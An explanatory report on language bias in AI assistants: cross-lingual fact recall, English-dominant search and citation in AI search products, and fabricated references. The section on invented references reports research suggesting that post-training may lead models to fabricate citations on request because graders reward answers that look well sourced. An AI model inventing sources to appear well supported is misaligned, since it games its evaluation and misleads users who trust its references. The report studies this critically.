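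The model had only 572 million parameters, and Persian may be an unusually hard case because it doesn't share an alphabet with English, whereas Yorùbá largely does. The largest models seem to carry over much more knowledge from English. On questions about British and American statistics, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, and they are very unlikely to have learned those figures from Yorùbá or Igbo text. This suggests, though only indirectly, that a strong model's answers in a low-resource language often come from English.

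### The same false statement in eight languages

If a model could access the same facts equally well in every language, it would reject a false statement in all of them. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a free database, and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object with a random or plausible alternative. Five models then judged each statement true or false.

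The results for Llama 3.1 8B on plausible replacements show the problem most clearly:

| Language | True statements accepted (%) | False statements rejected, subject replaced (%) | False statements rejected, object replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Korean | 88.4 | 29.4 | 29.8 |

Llama accepted about 70 percent of the false statements in Korean. Much of this came from a tendency to answer "true", and a test with only true statements would have ranked Korean slightly ahead of German. With true and false statements weighted equally, Llama scored about 71 percent in German and 59 percent in Korean, where answering "true" every time would score 50. The model was therefore worse at telling true from false in Korean by about 12 points, compared with a gap of 27 points on the false statements alone.

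Qwen3-14B had the opposite tendency. It accepted only 21.6 percent of true statements in Korean, so its success at rejecting false ones there is little evidence that it could tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash was fairly consistent across languages, but it had written the test sentences, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

In 59 of 80 comparisons, models rejected plausible false statements at least as often as random ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the models respond to how familiar a statement looks rather than whether it is true. If so, a reader can't rely on a model to catch a false claim just because the model can produce the correct fact.

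None of the eight languages is low-resource, and the researchers kept only facts whose subjects and objects had names in all eight. In a smaller test in Arabic, Llama accepted 86.4 percent of true statements but rejected only about 30 percent of the plausible false ones. Mistral Nemo, which had also done badly in Korean and Japanese, did not have this problem in Arabic. The weakness seems to depend on how developers trained each model, so these results are no basis for predicting what would happen in Yorùbá.

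### Is English the better route to local facts?

A model may understand English better than the local language but have learned local facts mainly from text in the local language. Scores combine these two effects, so Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them using roughly 80 models and 13 languages.

They asked two kinds of question, each in both English and the local language. Local questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture, while general questions don't. Because the two sets may differ in difficulty, the researchers estimated each model's ability, θ, separately from each question's difficulty, b:

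chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They then calculated three gaps:

- local gap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)
- global gap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)
- knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

The global gap estimates how much better or worse the model handles the local language in general. Subtracting it from the local gap should leave any advantage the local language has in accessing local knowledge. The table shows the averages, starting with the languages with the fewest resources.

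| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. These numbers are on a logarithmic scale of odds, not in percentage points. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly in English, the average gaps would reduce that chance in Telugu or Nepali to about 23 percent for a general question and 43 percent for a local one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language gives better access to local knowledge, but that weak command of the language hides the advantage.

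A user still gets the 43 percent. The knowledge gap describes what might happen if the model handled Telugu as well as English. The local gap describes which language works better now, which is still English for the two languages with the fewest resources.

The knowledge gap is probably too large as well. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local languages, while the local questions were translated into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the global gap and raises the local gap, both of which widen the difference between them. Native speakers checked the English translations, which should limit part of the problem. Translation also can't easily explain why Chinese models had a knowledge gap of +1.44 in Chinese when other models averaged +0.74. Some of the advantage therefore looks real, but +0.95 is best read as an upper estimate.

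Zhang and colleagues kept only models that scored above 35 percent on every set of questions, so the averages leave out models that could barely answer in one of the languages. Those models might behave quite differently. All the questions were multiple-choice, so a model had no chance to make something up.

Frontier models often do better in the local language than in English, both in this study and in INCLUDE-2.0. So did all five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) suggests that a system needn't choose one language, since searching a model's stored knowledge through several languages improved results for every model tested. English is a sensible fallback when a model handles the user's language badly, but it isn't always the best language for finding a local fact.

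### Does an undisclosed English source mislead?

Someone who asks in Yorùbá usually can't see which route the system took. The argument that this misleads the user has five premises:

1. A user who gets an answer in Yorùbá will tend to assume that it comes from Yorùbá or Nigerian material.
2. The answer actually comes from English text, much of it written abroad.
3. Knowing this would change how far the user trusts the answer, or where they check it.
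4. The assistant could tell the user at little cost.
5. Leaving someone with a false belief that matters, when one could easily correct it, misleads them.

It follows that the assistant misleads the user even if everything in its answer is true.

Premise 1 is a guess about users. Many Yorùbá speakers know that Nigerian government reports are in English and wouldn't expect a Yorùbá source for the birth rate. Premise 2 also combines a source's language with its origin, but a source in English can be local, as the National Population Commission's report is. Whether premise 3 holds depends on the question, as three examples show.

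The speed of light in a vacuum is a physical constant, defined as 299,792,458 meters per second. A Yorùbá textbook and an English one should give the same number. The language of the source gives the user no reason to trust the answer more or less, so premise 3 fails in this case.

People can vote from the age of 16 in Ecuador and from 18 in the United States. Suppose someone in Ecuador asks a model in Kichwa, an Indigenous language spoken there, how old people must be to vote. The model answers 18, because most of the English text it learned from is about countries with that voting age. This answer is wrong for the user, and adding "according to English sources" would barely help, since plenty of English pages give the right age for Ecuador. "In the United States, people can vote at 18" would be much better, because it is true and shows the user that the model answered about a different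 country. A Yorùbá speaker in Nigeria could get the same unqualified answer and never notice that the model had relied on text about other countries, because the voting age in Nigeria is also 18.

**A disputed local event.** Suppose farmers and herders clash near a town in southwestern Nigeria. Two English news reports rely on a police statement that the herders attacked first. Witnesses disagree in Yorùbá interviews on local radio, but nobody puts the recordings online. A model that repeats the police account in fluent Yorùbá may sound as though it is reporting what townspeople say. The user has good reason to want to know the account's source, and premise 3 holds. Even so, "the police said" is more useful than "this comes from English", because a Nigerian newspaper could have carried either side's account in English.

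The argument therefore works best for disputed events, where the user mainly needs to know whose account they are getting. The source's language still matters to a user who wants to check the source but can't read English.

### Can a model know where its knowledge came from?

A more basic objection to Premise 4 is that a model answering from stored knowledge has no record of where it learned a fact. Researchers can't recover the source by looking inside the model, either. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), it is still largely unknown whether models store facts in parameters shared by all languages or in separate ones for each language. A fact may also have appeared in both English and Yorùbá text, so there may be no single source to report.

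Requiring a source could make matters worse, because the model might invent one, and a user is better off with no source than with a fabricated one.

Although this objection rules out tracing each answer to a document, an assistant can still truthfully say that it is answering from training, that most of its training text was in English, and that it hasn't checked a source. It doesn't need to know where a particular fact came from to say this. But users would soon ignore such a notice if it appeared under every answer, even one about the speed of light. It would be more useful on questions about local events, laws and recent statistics, where the source is more likely to affect the answer.

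The objection does not apply when the assistant uses retrieval, because the system can show the user the language and publisher of the pages it fetched, which are often in English. If it does not, the developer has chosen not to show information the system already has.

### What OpenAI's rules say

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these could settle when an assistant should mention its sources. OpenAI released the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganized the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, includes helping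 people understand and choose for themselves.

Read naturally, honesty about what a model does would cover its searches, so an assistant that found the birth rate on an English page shouldn't imply that it consulted a Yorùbá one. Honesty about uncertainty would cover a model that isn't sure whether the rate is 4.8 or 5.3. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. A model's weaker command of Yorùbá would seem to be one of those limits.

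These principles are general, though, and the published summaries of the five values don't mention the language of an answer or of its sources. Developers and models have to work out what the principles require in a case like the clash between farmers and herders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a related criticism of the new version, that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

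A rule about uncertainty also covers only part of the problem. In the clash example, the police account might appear many times in the model's training data, with no sign that anyone disputes it. The model could then accurately report its confidence and still give the user only one side.

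## Which languages' pages AI search finds and cites

Researchers can check which languages the pages an assistant finds on the web are in. Their findings matter to a large share of users, since people who mostly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

### Five steps from question to citation

Suppose the person who asked in Yorùbá about Nigeria's birth rate is using an assistant with web search. The assistant produces its answer in five steps, and English material can displace local material at any of them.

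1. The model either searches or answers from stored knowledge, which rests mostly on English text.
2. The model writes one or more search queries, which may be in English even though the question was in Yorùbá.
3. A search engine finds matching pages and ranks them. English pages may outrank Yorùbá ones, or there may be no Yorùbá page to find.
4. The model writes the answer from the highest-ranked pages. It may use an English page and ignore a Yorùbá one beside it.
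5. The model attaches citations. It may credit an English page for a statement that a Yorùbá page supports better.

Citing an English page is sometimes reasonable. A Yorùbá page on the birth rate, for example, could only repeat the official English report. Users lose more when AI search cites English pages and misses information found only on local pages, such as the phone number of a nearby clinic.

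### Searching in English for a question in Turkish

ChatGPT often runs several background searches before it answers. Peec AI's *ChatGPT searches in English*, which the analytics company published in February 2026, covers more than 10 million prompts and 20 million of these searches. The company kept only prompts whose language matched the user's location, such as Polish prompts from Poland. For non-English prompts, 43 percent of the searches were in English, and nearly 78 percent of the prompts led to at least one English search. The share of prompts with an English search ranged from 66 percent for Spanish to 94 percent for Turkish.

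Peec AI sells data about AI search and took the prompts from its own platform, so they may not resemble what ordinary users ask. The languages it names also have far more text online than Yorùbá. Still, the users' location can't explain the English searches, because they were in countries where people speak the language of the prompt.

Adding an English search keeps the local results, and sometimes only the English search finds anything. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) counts the pages returned by searches for material on clinical cases in six languages. Google found nothing for 54.8 percent of the searches in Basque and 31.4 percent of those in Kazakh, but it always found something in English. A search service from Cohere found nothing for only 17.7 percent of the Basque searches, so there may be Basque pages that Google didn't return,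 although they may have been less relevant.

English is not always the best language to search in. *CocoonBench* (2026) gave AI agents the same search tasks in English, Chinese and a third language designated for each task, and found that neither English nor Chinese worked best for every model. The choice of language affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash most, changing its accuracy by up to 11.5 percentage points.

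### How ranking favors two languages

Search engines match queries to pages in two main ways. Keyword search scores a page by the words it shares with the query, so a Yorùbá query mostly finds Yorùbá pages. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the meanings are similar. A Yorùbá query can then find an English page that shares no words with it.

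*Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) compared a standard keyword method, BM25, with a dense retriever. BM25's top 100 results were mostly in the query's language. The dense retriever returned many more documents in other languages, and its results reflected how many documents each language had in the collection. On a mostly English web, such a retriever would return mostly English pages.

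Embeddings can encode a text's language as well as its meaning, which makes search favor texts in the language of the query. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that multilingual-E5, a retriever that works comparatively well across languages, favored the query language almost as strongly as BM25 did. *SHIFT* (2026) found the same bias in the best multilingual retrievers and reduced it by subtracting a list of numbers representing each document's language from that document's embedding.

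Other work finds a preference for English instead. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measured how far documents moved up the ranking when they were translated into the query language. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) English documents received close to the maximum preference score, often higher than documents in the query language. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found preferences for both English and the query language in rerankers, the programs that reorder the first results before the model reads them. With one reranker, about 60 percent of the documents were in English or the query language. That doesn't prove a bias, since more of the relevant documents may be in those languages.

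These findings are compatible if ranking favors English and the query language over other languages. Someone searching in Yorùbá would get whatever Yorùbá pages exist, followed by English ones, while a Hausa page about the same event would rank low. All of these experiments used research systems, and commercial search engines may rank pages differently.

Evidence from commercial products is mixed. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent Google 500 everyday English queries and their Chinese translations, then listed the websites that appeared in the AI-generated summaries for each language. Of the 5,341 different websites, only 179 (3.4%) appeared in both lists. This measure counts a site that appears once as much as one that appears in a hundred summaries, so the overlap looks smaller than it would to a typical reader. But Google clearly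 didn't answer the Chinese queries from the same pages as the English ones, and Chinese Wikipedia was among the sites it showed most often. Chinese has an enormous amount of text online, so the result doesn't carry over to a language with little, such as Yorùbá.

The trade publication Search Engine Land analyzed dozens of multilingual websites and found that ChatGPT strongly favored their English pages, unlike Google's AI search and Microsoft's Copilot. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) tested four language models with web access and three ordinary search engines on questions about Latin American news. The language models used less local news and a less diverse set of outlets than the search engines.

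### Mental-health answers in seven languages

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited what users see in three free products: ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, the generated summary on Google's results page. The team collected answers in June and July 2026 in English, Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. They classed Nepali and Twi as low-resource.

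Native speakers translated three questions into each language: how depression is diagnosed, what crisis resources there are for suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental-health information are most trustworthy. Seven people entered the questions and copied down every source. They asked each question five times as written and five times with "List your sources" added, which makes 90 answers per language, 30 from each product.

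On these questions, the English answers had 12.3 sources on average and the others 9.2. Spanish came closest to English at 11.2, and Twi was lowest at 7.1. Most of the variation came from particular products:

- **ChatGPT** averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi. It gave no sources for 33 percent of the Twi answers and 23 percent of the Japanese ones.
- **Google's AI Overview** gave no sources for 30 percent of the Hindi answers.
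- **Perplexity** averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, probably because it displays a fixed number of source cards.

Scarcity of text can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese has plenty of text online and ChatGPT still gave no sources in nearly a quarter of its Japanese answers. Answers without sources also account for only part of the drop in Twi. ChatGPT averaged 4.3 sources across its 30 Twi answers, or about 129 in total. If ten of those answers had none, the other 20 averaged about 6.5.

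The size of the drop is uncertain because ChatGPT sometimes produces extremely long lists of sources, which can raise an average based on 30 answers. Across all 20 questions that the team asked in English, it averaged 32 sources, but its median was between 10 and 12, about the same as the other products. Users who ask a question only once may also get answers with no sources more often than reported, because annotators were instructed to repeat a question up to five times if the answer had none.

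### When the model doesn't search

A second test in the same study suggests why some answers have no sources. The researchers sent the questions to OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini through the company's API, with web search available. The model used search for only half of the questions. When it didn't search, it still wrote a substantial answer, but without citations.

Asking for sources made a large difference. The published totals also allow one to work out the rates for the six other languages combined:

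| Questions | Searched, no request for sources | Searched, sources requested |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Other six languages | 4 of 90 | 69 of 90 |

Someone who asked in another language without requesting sources therefore nearly always got an answer from stored knowledge. The English set included 17 questions that the researchers didn't translate, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model runs the free version of ChatGPT. That version gave sources in most of its answers, so it searched more often than this model did.

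### Twi pages outside Ghana

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how many sources suited the language of the question. Their stricter measure counted a source only if its web address ended in the code of a country associated with the language, such as .jp for Japanese. For Twi, about 16 of 640 citations (2.5 percent) met this condition.

This measure leaves out Twi pages on international websites, so the researchers also counted addresses with another sign of the language, such as a language code, characters from its script or a language setting. This raised the share for Twi to 37.6 percent, or about 240 citations.

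| Language | National domains only (%) | With other signs of the language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Ukrainian | 31.1 | 42.6 |
| Hindi | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| Nepali | 3.9 | 24.9 |
| Twi | 2.5 | 37.6 |

Nearly all the suitable Japanese sources were on Japanese domains. Most of the suitable Spanish sources were on domains outside the Spanish-speaking world, and these were largely translations on US government websites such as MedlinePlus. If the Twi figure is right, Twi depends even more on pages hosted elsewhere. Such pages can be in the reader's language but meant for people in another country, so someone in Ghana who asks for help with suicidal thoughts may get a Twi page that lists an American hotline.

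The 37.6 percent figure is uncertain, though, because the classifier used only the addresses. Nobody checked that the links worked or that the pages were in Twi. Short codes can be ambiguous, since "tw" stands for Twi as a language but Taiwan as a country. The classifier may also miss local pages, because a Ghanaian clinic with a .com or .org address may count as neither local nor Twi. All the annotators were in the United States, and a user in Accra might see more Ghanaian pages.

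Some citations were plainly irrelevant. For a Hindi question about diagnosing depression, one product listed Broadway tickets to the musical *Hamilton* alongside pages on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. It had apparently matched the English name, so it may have been searching in English.

### News in six languages

A figure that comes from an English page and differs slightly from the one in the local press is much harder to notice than a missing source or a link to a musical. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested for such errors over 14 days in February 2026. They took each day's articles from six BBC services whose own journalists write for a particular region. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day, in the language of the service, for a total of 2,100. Six chatbots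 answered them with their own web search switched on.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all six chatbots and for two of them.

| BBC service | All six | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada (English) | 91.3 | 96.6 | 88.6 |
| Turkish | 90.0 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| Russian | 89.9 | 98.0 | 86.9 |
| Arabic | 89.2 | 97.7 | 87.4 |
| Afrique (French) | 88.9 | 94.9 | 85.7 |
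| Hindi | 79.3 | 90.0 | 75.4 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, while accuracy in the other four languages was within 2.4 points of English. Guessing would give 20 percent. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy was about 16 points lower overall, so these figures overstate the chatbots' accuracy.

Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although five of the six services publish in other languages. For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia was the most cited site, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent, but the chatbots answered from English sources that gave 10 to 12 percent for a different period and scope.

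But English Wikipedia led only narrowly in Hindi, with 3.1 percent of the citations, followed by Hindustan Times with 2.5 percent, the Hindi-language Aaj Tak with 2.2 percent and India Today with 2.1 percent. Hindustan Times and India Today are Indian news organizations that publish in English, so the chatbots were citing some local journalism, but not much of it in Hindi.

Suzgun and colleagues think the turn to English sources helps explain the low Hindi score. When they had language models classify all 1,497 errors, 38.8 percent were cases where the search found nothing useful. In another 32.7 percent, it found a page on the right topic with different details. But the second kind made up about the same share of errors in the French service for Africa (39.5 percent) as in Hindi (38.5 percent). English sources were also prominent in Russian, where English Wikipedia and the Guardian together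 received 5.4 percent of the citations, more than twice the share of the most cited Russian outlet. Yet accuracy in Russian was almost 90 percent, so heavy use of English pages evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. It probably does more harm when a story is too local for the English press to cover in detail.

BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots did worse on those subjects across all the services. This explains only part of the Hindi gap. The BBC also tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages, so most of the chatbots had to find the facts elsewhere, which is presumably harder for a village accident than for a presidential speech. All the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the rankings.

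Web search helped less in Hindi than in the other languages. Without search, the five chatbots in that test scored between 31 and 46 points lower on the American and Canadian questions, while GPT-5 scored only about 15 points lower in Hindi. Hindi has far more text online than Yorùbá or Twi, so this test doesn't measure how much search would help speakers of those languages.

### The same document in two languages

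An audit of finished products can't establish why English pages appear so often. They may rank higher or be more relevant. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) isolated the final step, attaching the citation, by changing a document's language while keeping its content fixed.

1. They took 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question came with a few relevant English documents that people had collected.
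2. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short answer from those documents, with numbered citations.
3. Other models checked that the cited document supported each sentence that had a single citation. This left 792 sentences.
4. Google Translate put the cited document into another language, while the other documents stayed in English.
5. The model under test received the question, the documents and one sentence, followed by an opening bracket. It was correct if its most probable next piece of text was the number of the cited document.

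The accuracy for a language ℓ, and its gap from English, are

Acc(ℓ) = correct predictions when the cited document is in ℓ / all predictions

Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English)

Qwen-3 14B chose the right document 83.0 percent of the time when it was in English and 54.7 percent when it was in Swahili:

Δ(Swahili) = 54.7 − 83.0 = −28.3 percentage points

Out of 792 sentences, that is about 224 more wrong citations, although the content of the documents was meant to be the same.

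| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Δ(Swahili) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2 | 80.2 | 74.0 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.0 | 67.3 | −18.6 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0 | 77.4 | 54.7 | −28.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.1 | 53.0 | −14.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6 | 51.9 | 30.4 | −32.2 |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0 | 49.1 | 22.4 | −37.6 |

All six models did best in English and worst, or nearly worst, in Swahili. The drop was generally largest when the cited document was in the middle of the input. Ki and colleagues also hid parts of the documents and measured how much this changed the probability that the model would write the sentence. English documents also had the most influence in this test, so the advantage of English affects what the models write as well as what they cite.

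They describe these gaps as a preference for English, but a model that reads Swahili poorly would produce the same result. In another experiment, they put all the documents into Swahili but left the question and the sentence in English, and Qwen-3 14B's accuracy rose from 54.7 to 62.8 percent. About 8 of the 28 points therefore depended on competition from English documents. The other 20 remained even with no English document to prefer, so they more likely reflect difficulty in reading Swahili or in matching it to an English sentence. A developer could correct a preference by adjusting the ranking or the instructions, but might need to train the model further to improve its reading.

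The researchers needed access to the models' parameters, so they used only open-weight models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview may attach citations differently, and larger models may have smaller gaps.

### When the question isn't in English

Speakers of low-resource languages often ask in those languages, and then the preference tends to shift toward the language of the question. Ki and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions and sentences in each of the eight other languages. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the language of the question and the rest were in English.

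The result for Qwen-3 14B in Swahili was less clear. When the other documents were in English, the model cited the right document 74.3 percent of the time if that document was in English and 69.7 percent if it was in Swahili. When the other documents were in Swahili, the rates were 73.5 percent for English and 75.9 percent for Swahili.

All the non-English documents in these experiments were machine translations, which might be harder to use than originals. The researchers therefore ran another test with questions and documents that people had written in the eight languages, and translated the cited document into English. Every model did better with the original than with the English translation in every language. For Qwen-3 14B in Swahili, accuracy was 71.0 percent with the original and 62.3 percent with the translation. Poor translation could explain some of this gap too, since the English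 versions were now the translated ones.

Ki and colleagues found almost no correlation between a document's translation score and whether a model cited it correctly, and they argue from this that translation quality matters little. That is hard to accept in general, because when they replaced Google Translate with a system whose Arabic translations had much lower quality scores, Qwen-3 14B's accuracy on Arabic documents fell from 72.6 to 26.3 percent. For Swahili, accuracy fell only from 54.7 to 50.9 percent, so the large Swahili gap doesn't depend on one translator.

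The wording of the sentences may also favor one language. In the experiments with the Reddit questions, o3 wrote each sentence from documents in the same language as the question. A document in that language is likely to share words with the sentence, so a model could match the two without generally preferring that language.

### Citing an irrelevant page

Real searches also return pages that don't answer the question. To imitate this, Ki and colleagues took 231 English questions and gave the models one relevant and one irrelevant document for each. The irrelevant ones were passages that a search had retrieved and people had rejected, so many were on the right topic. The results for Qwen-3 14B were:

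| Relevant document | Irrelevant document | Correct citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 96.1 |
| Swahili | English | 89.6 |
| English | Swahili | 97.4 |

Translating the relevant document into Swahili led to about 15 more wrong citations. In one example with Korean, the model was asked how long the Omo River in Ethiopia is. The Korean document gave the length as 760 kilometers, but the model cited the English document, which described where the river begins and gave no length.

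The paper overstates these results when it says that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents. Qwen-3 14B chose the relevant Swahili document nine times out of ten. Llama-3.1 8B did slightly better when the relevant document was in Swahili (97.4 percent) than when both were in English (94.4 percent). Aya23 8B did much worse with the Swahili document, falling from 73.6 to 56.7 percent, but its developers hadn't trained it to support Swahili.

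With questions in other languages, the models tended to make the opposite mistake. They were generally least accurate when the relevant document was in English and the irrelevant one was in the language of the question, most clearly in Bengali and Swahili. A Swahili speaker may therefore get a citation to a Swahili page that doesn't contain the answer instead of the English page that does.

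## Invented references and how they are detected

A model that answers from stored knowledge has no record of where it learned anything. If someone asks it for a source, it has to compose a reference, and the work it names may not exist.

### How a model composes a reference

Suppose the Yorùbá speaker who wanted Nigeria's birth rate also asks for a local report on it, and the assistant can't search. The model has seen too little about any such report to reproduce a reference to one. It still predicts each part of a reference from the parts before it:

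1. A reference usually opens with an author, and for a Nigerian statistical report a state statistics office is a likely one.
2. A date follows. The question was about 2023, so 2023 or 2024 fits.
3. The title has to suit the topic and the author, which makes words like "fertility" and "bulletin" probable.
4. The publisher, volume, page numbers and identifier come last, in whatever format they normally take.

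The probability of the whole reference is a product of these steps:

p(reference) = p(author) × p(date | author) × p(title | author, date) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor measures how well one part of the reference fits the parts before it, not whether the work exists. The same steps produce the real title and page numbers for a reference that appeared thousands of times in the training text, but the right form with the wrong content for a work that hardly appeared there.

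Language models easily learn the form of a reference because millions of references share a few formats. Those formats change little between languages, so a model can probably produce a well-formed reference to a Yorùbá work even if it was trained on little Yorùbá text.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyzed one invented reference. Asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article by four authors in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, but no such article exists. Some of the authors' names come from one real study, the opening of the title from another, and the journal from a third, while the rest of the title and the numbers match nothing.

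Even references to real papers look as if the model filled in the parts separately. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave an identifier leading to it. The journal was right in 97.1 percent of them and the year in 95.8 percent, but the author list in only 51.7 percent. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented. If errors in the three fields were independent, all three would be right in about 0.971 × 0.958 × 0.517 = 48 percent of references, and the observed share was 48.3 percent. This match is weak evidence that the parts were filled in separately, because with those three rates the share had to be between about 45 and 52 percent.

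### Why rarely cited works are the most exposed

Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were for real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Only those 17 are fabricated as defined here.

Niimi then used each real paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a stand-in for how often its reference appears in training data. A program scored how similar the model's version was to the true record, on a scale from 0 for the worst record in the sample to 1 for the best. The fitted curve is

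similarity = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.360 + 0.523 ln c))

where c is the number of citations. It gives 0.24 for a paper with 10 citations, 0.50 for one with 90, and 0.80 for one with 1,248. Niimi treats 90 citations as the point where recall begins to replace invention, and 1,248 as the point beyond which the model reproduces records almost word for word.

The curve rises smoothly, so neither number is a sharp threshold. The halfway point depends on the best and worst records in the sample, and 1,248 is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect ones. The sample also contains few obscure papers, since half had more than about 800 citations. The 17 fabricated references aren't on the curve because a work that doesn't exist has no citation record to compare. The curve therefore shows that models misquote less-cited papers more, but it is only indirect evidence that they replace those papers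 with invented ones.

Titles and first authors also improve at lower citation counts than coauthors and journal names, which stay mostly wrong until a paper has roughly 1,000 citations. Niimi found no relationship between citations and the accuracy of the year, and concludes that the model guesses the year from the period when a topic was popular. The prompt could be a simpler explanation, because it asked for recent papers and showed 2023 as the sample year. All four of the faulty records that Niimi examines in detail give 2023.

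Other evidence links fabrication to obscurity. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models. The real works among them had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, by an average of 19.1 percentage points. In an earlier test that Naser summarizes, GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar disorders.

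This research all covers literature with plenty of text online. An article in a small Nigerian journal may have only a handful of citations, mostly in works that are not online. If the pattern holds, a model would almost never reproduce a reference to it correctly.

### What a request for sources does

Naser's models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. Whether a model invents references therefore depends largely on whether the user asks for them, though a chatbot's hidden instructions could also include that request.

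Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether training makes models more likely to meet a request by inventing something. The experiment put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to open-weight models saved at several stages of training. Base models have only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train them on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in most base models. The change in fabrication was 47.8 percentage points larger after post-training, and 41.5 points larger when Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer instead did not have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

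One explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, because the people or programs judging them seldom check the references. As evidence for this, Naboulsi trained a scoring program on surface features such as the number of citations. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce references on request. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it didn't. The reward explanation is therefore possible but unproven.

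When search is available, a request for sources can instead prompt the model to look for real pages. Nguyen and colleagues saw this with gpt-5.4-mini, but even when they requested sources, the model answered 21 of the 90 questions in languages other than English without searching. Any reference in those answers would have had to come from stored knowledge.

### Fabrication rates in 2026

Three audits from 2026 tested models without web search. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Naser asked for lists of references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked for references to support 144 claims.

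| Audit | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, released from March 2023 to May 2026 | 10.2 to 98.4% of responses fabricated |
| Naser | 10, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.4 to 56.8% of references unconfirmed |
| Zhao, Tang and Qian | 4, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet | At most 47.5% of references found to exist |

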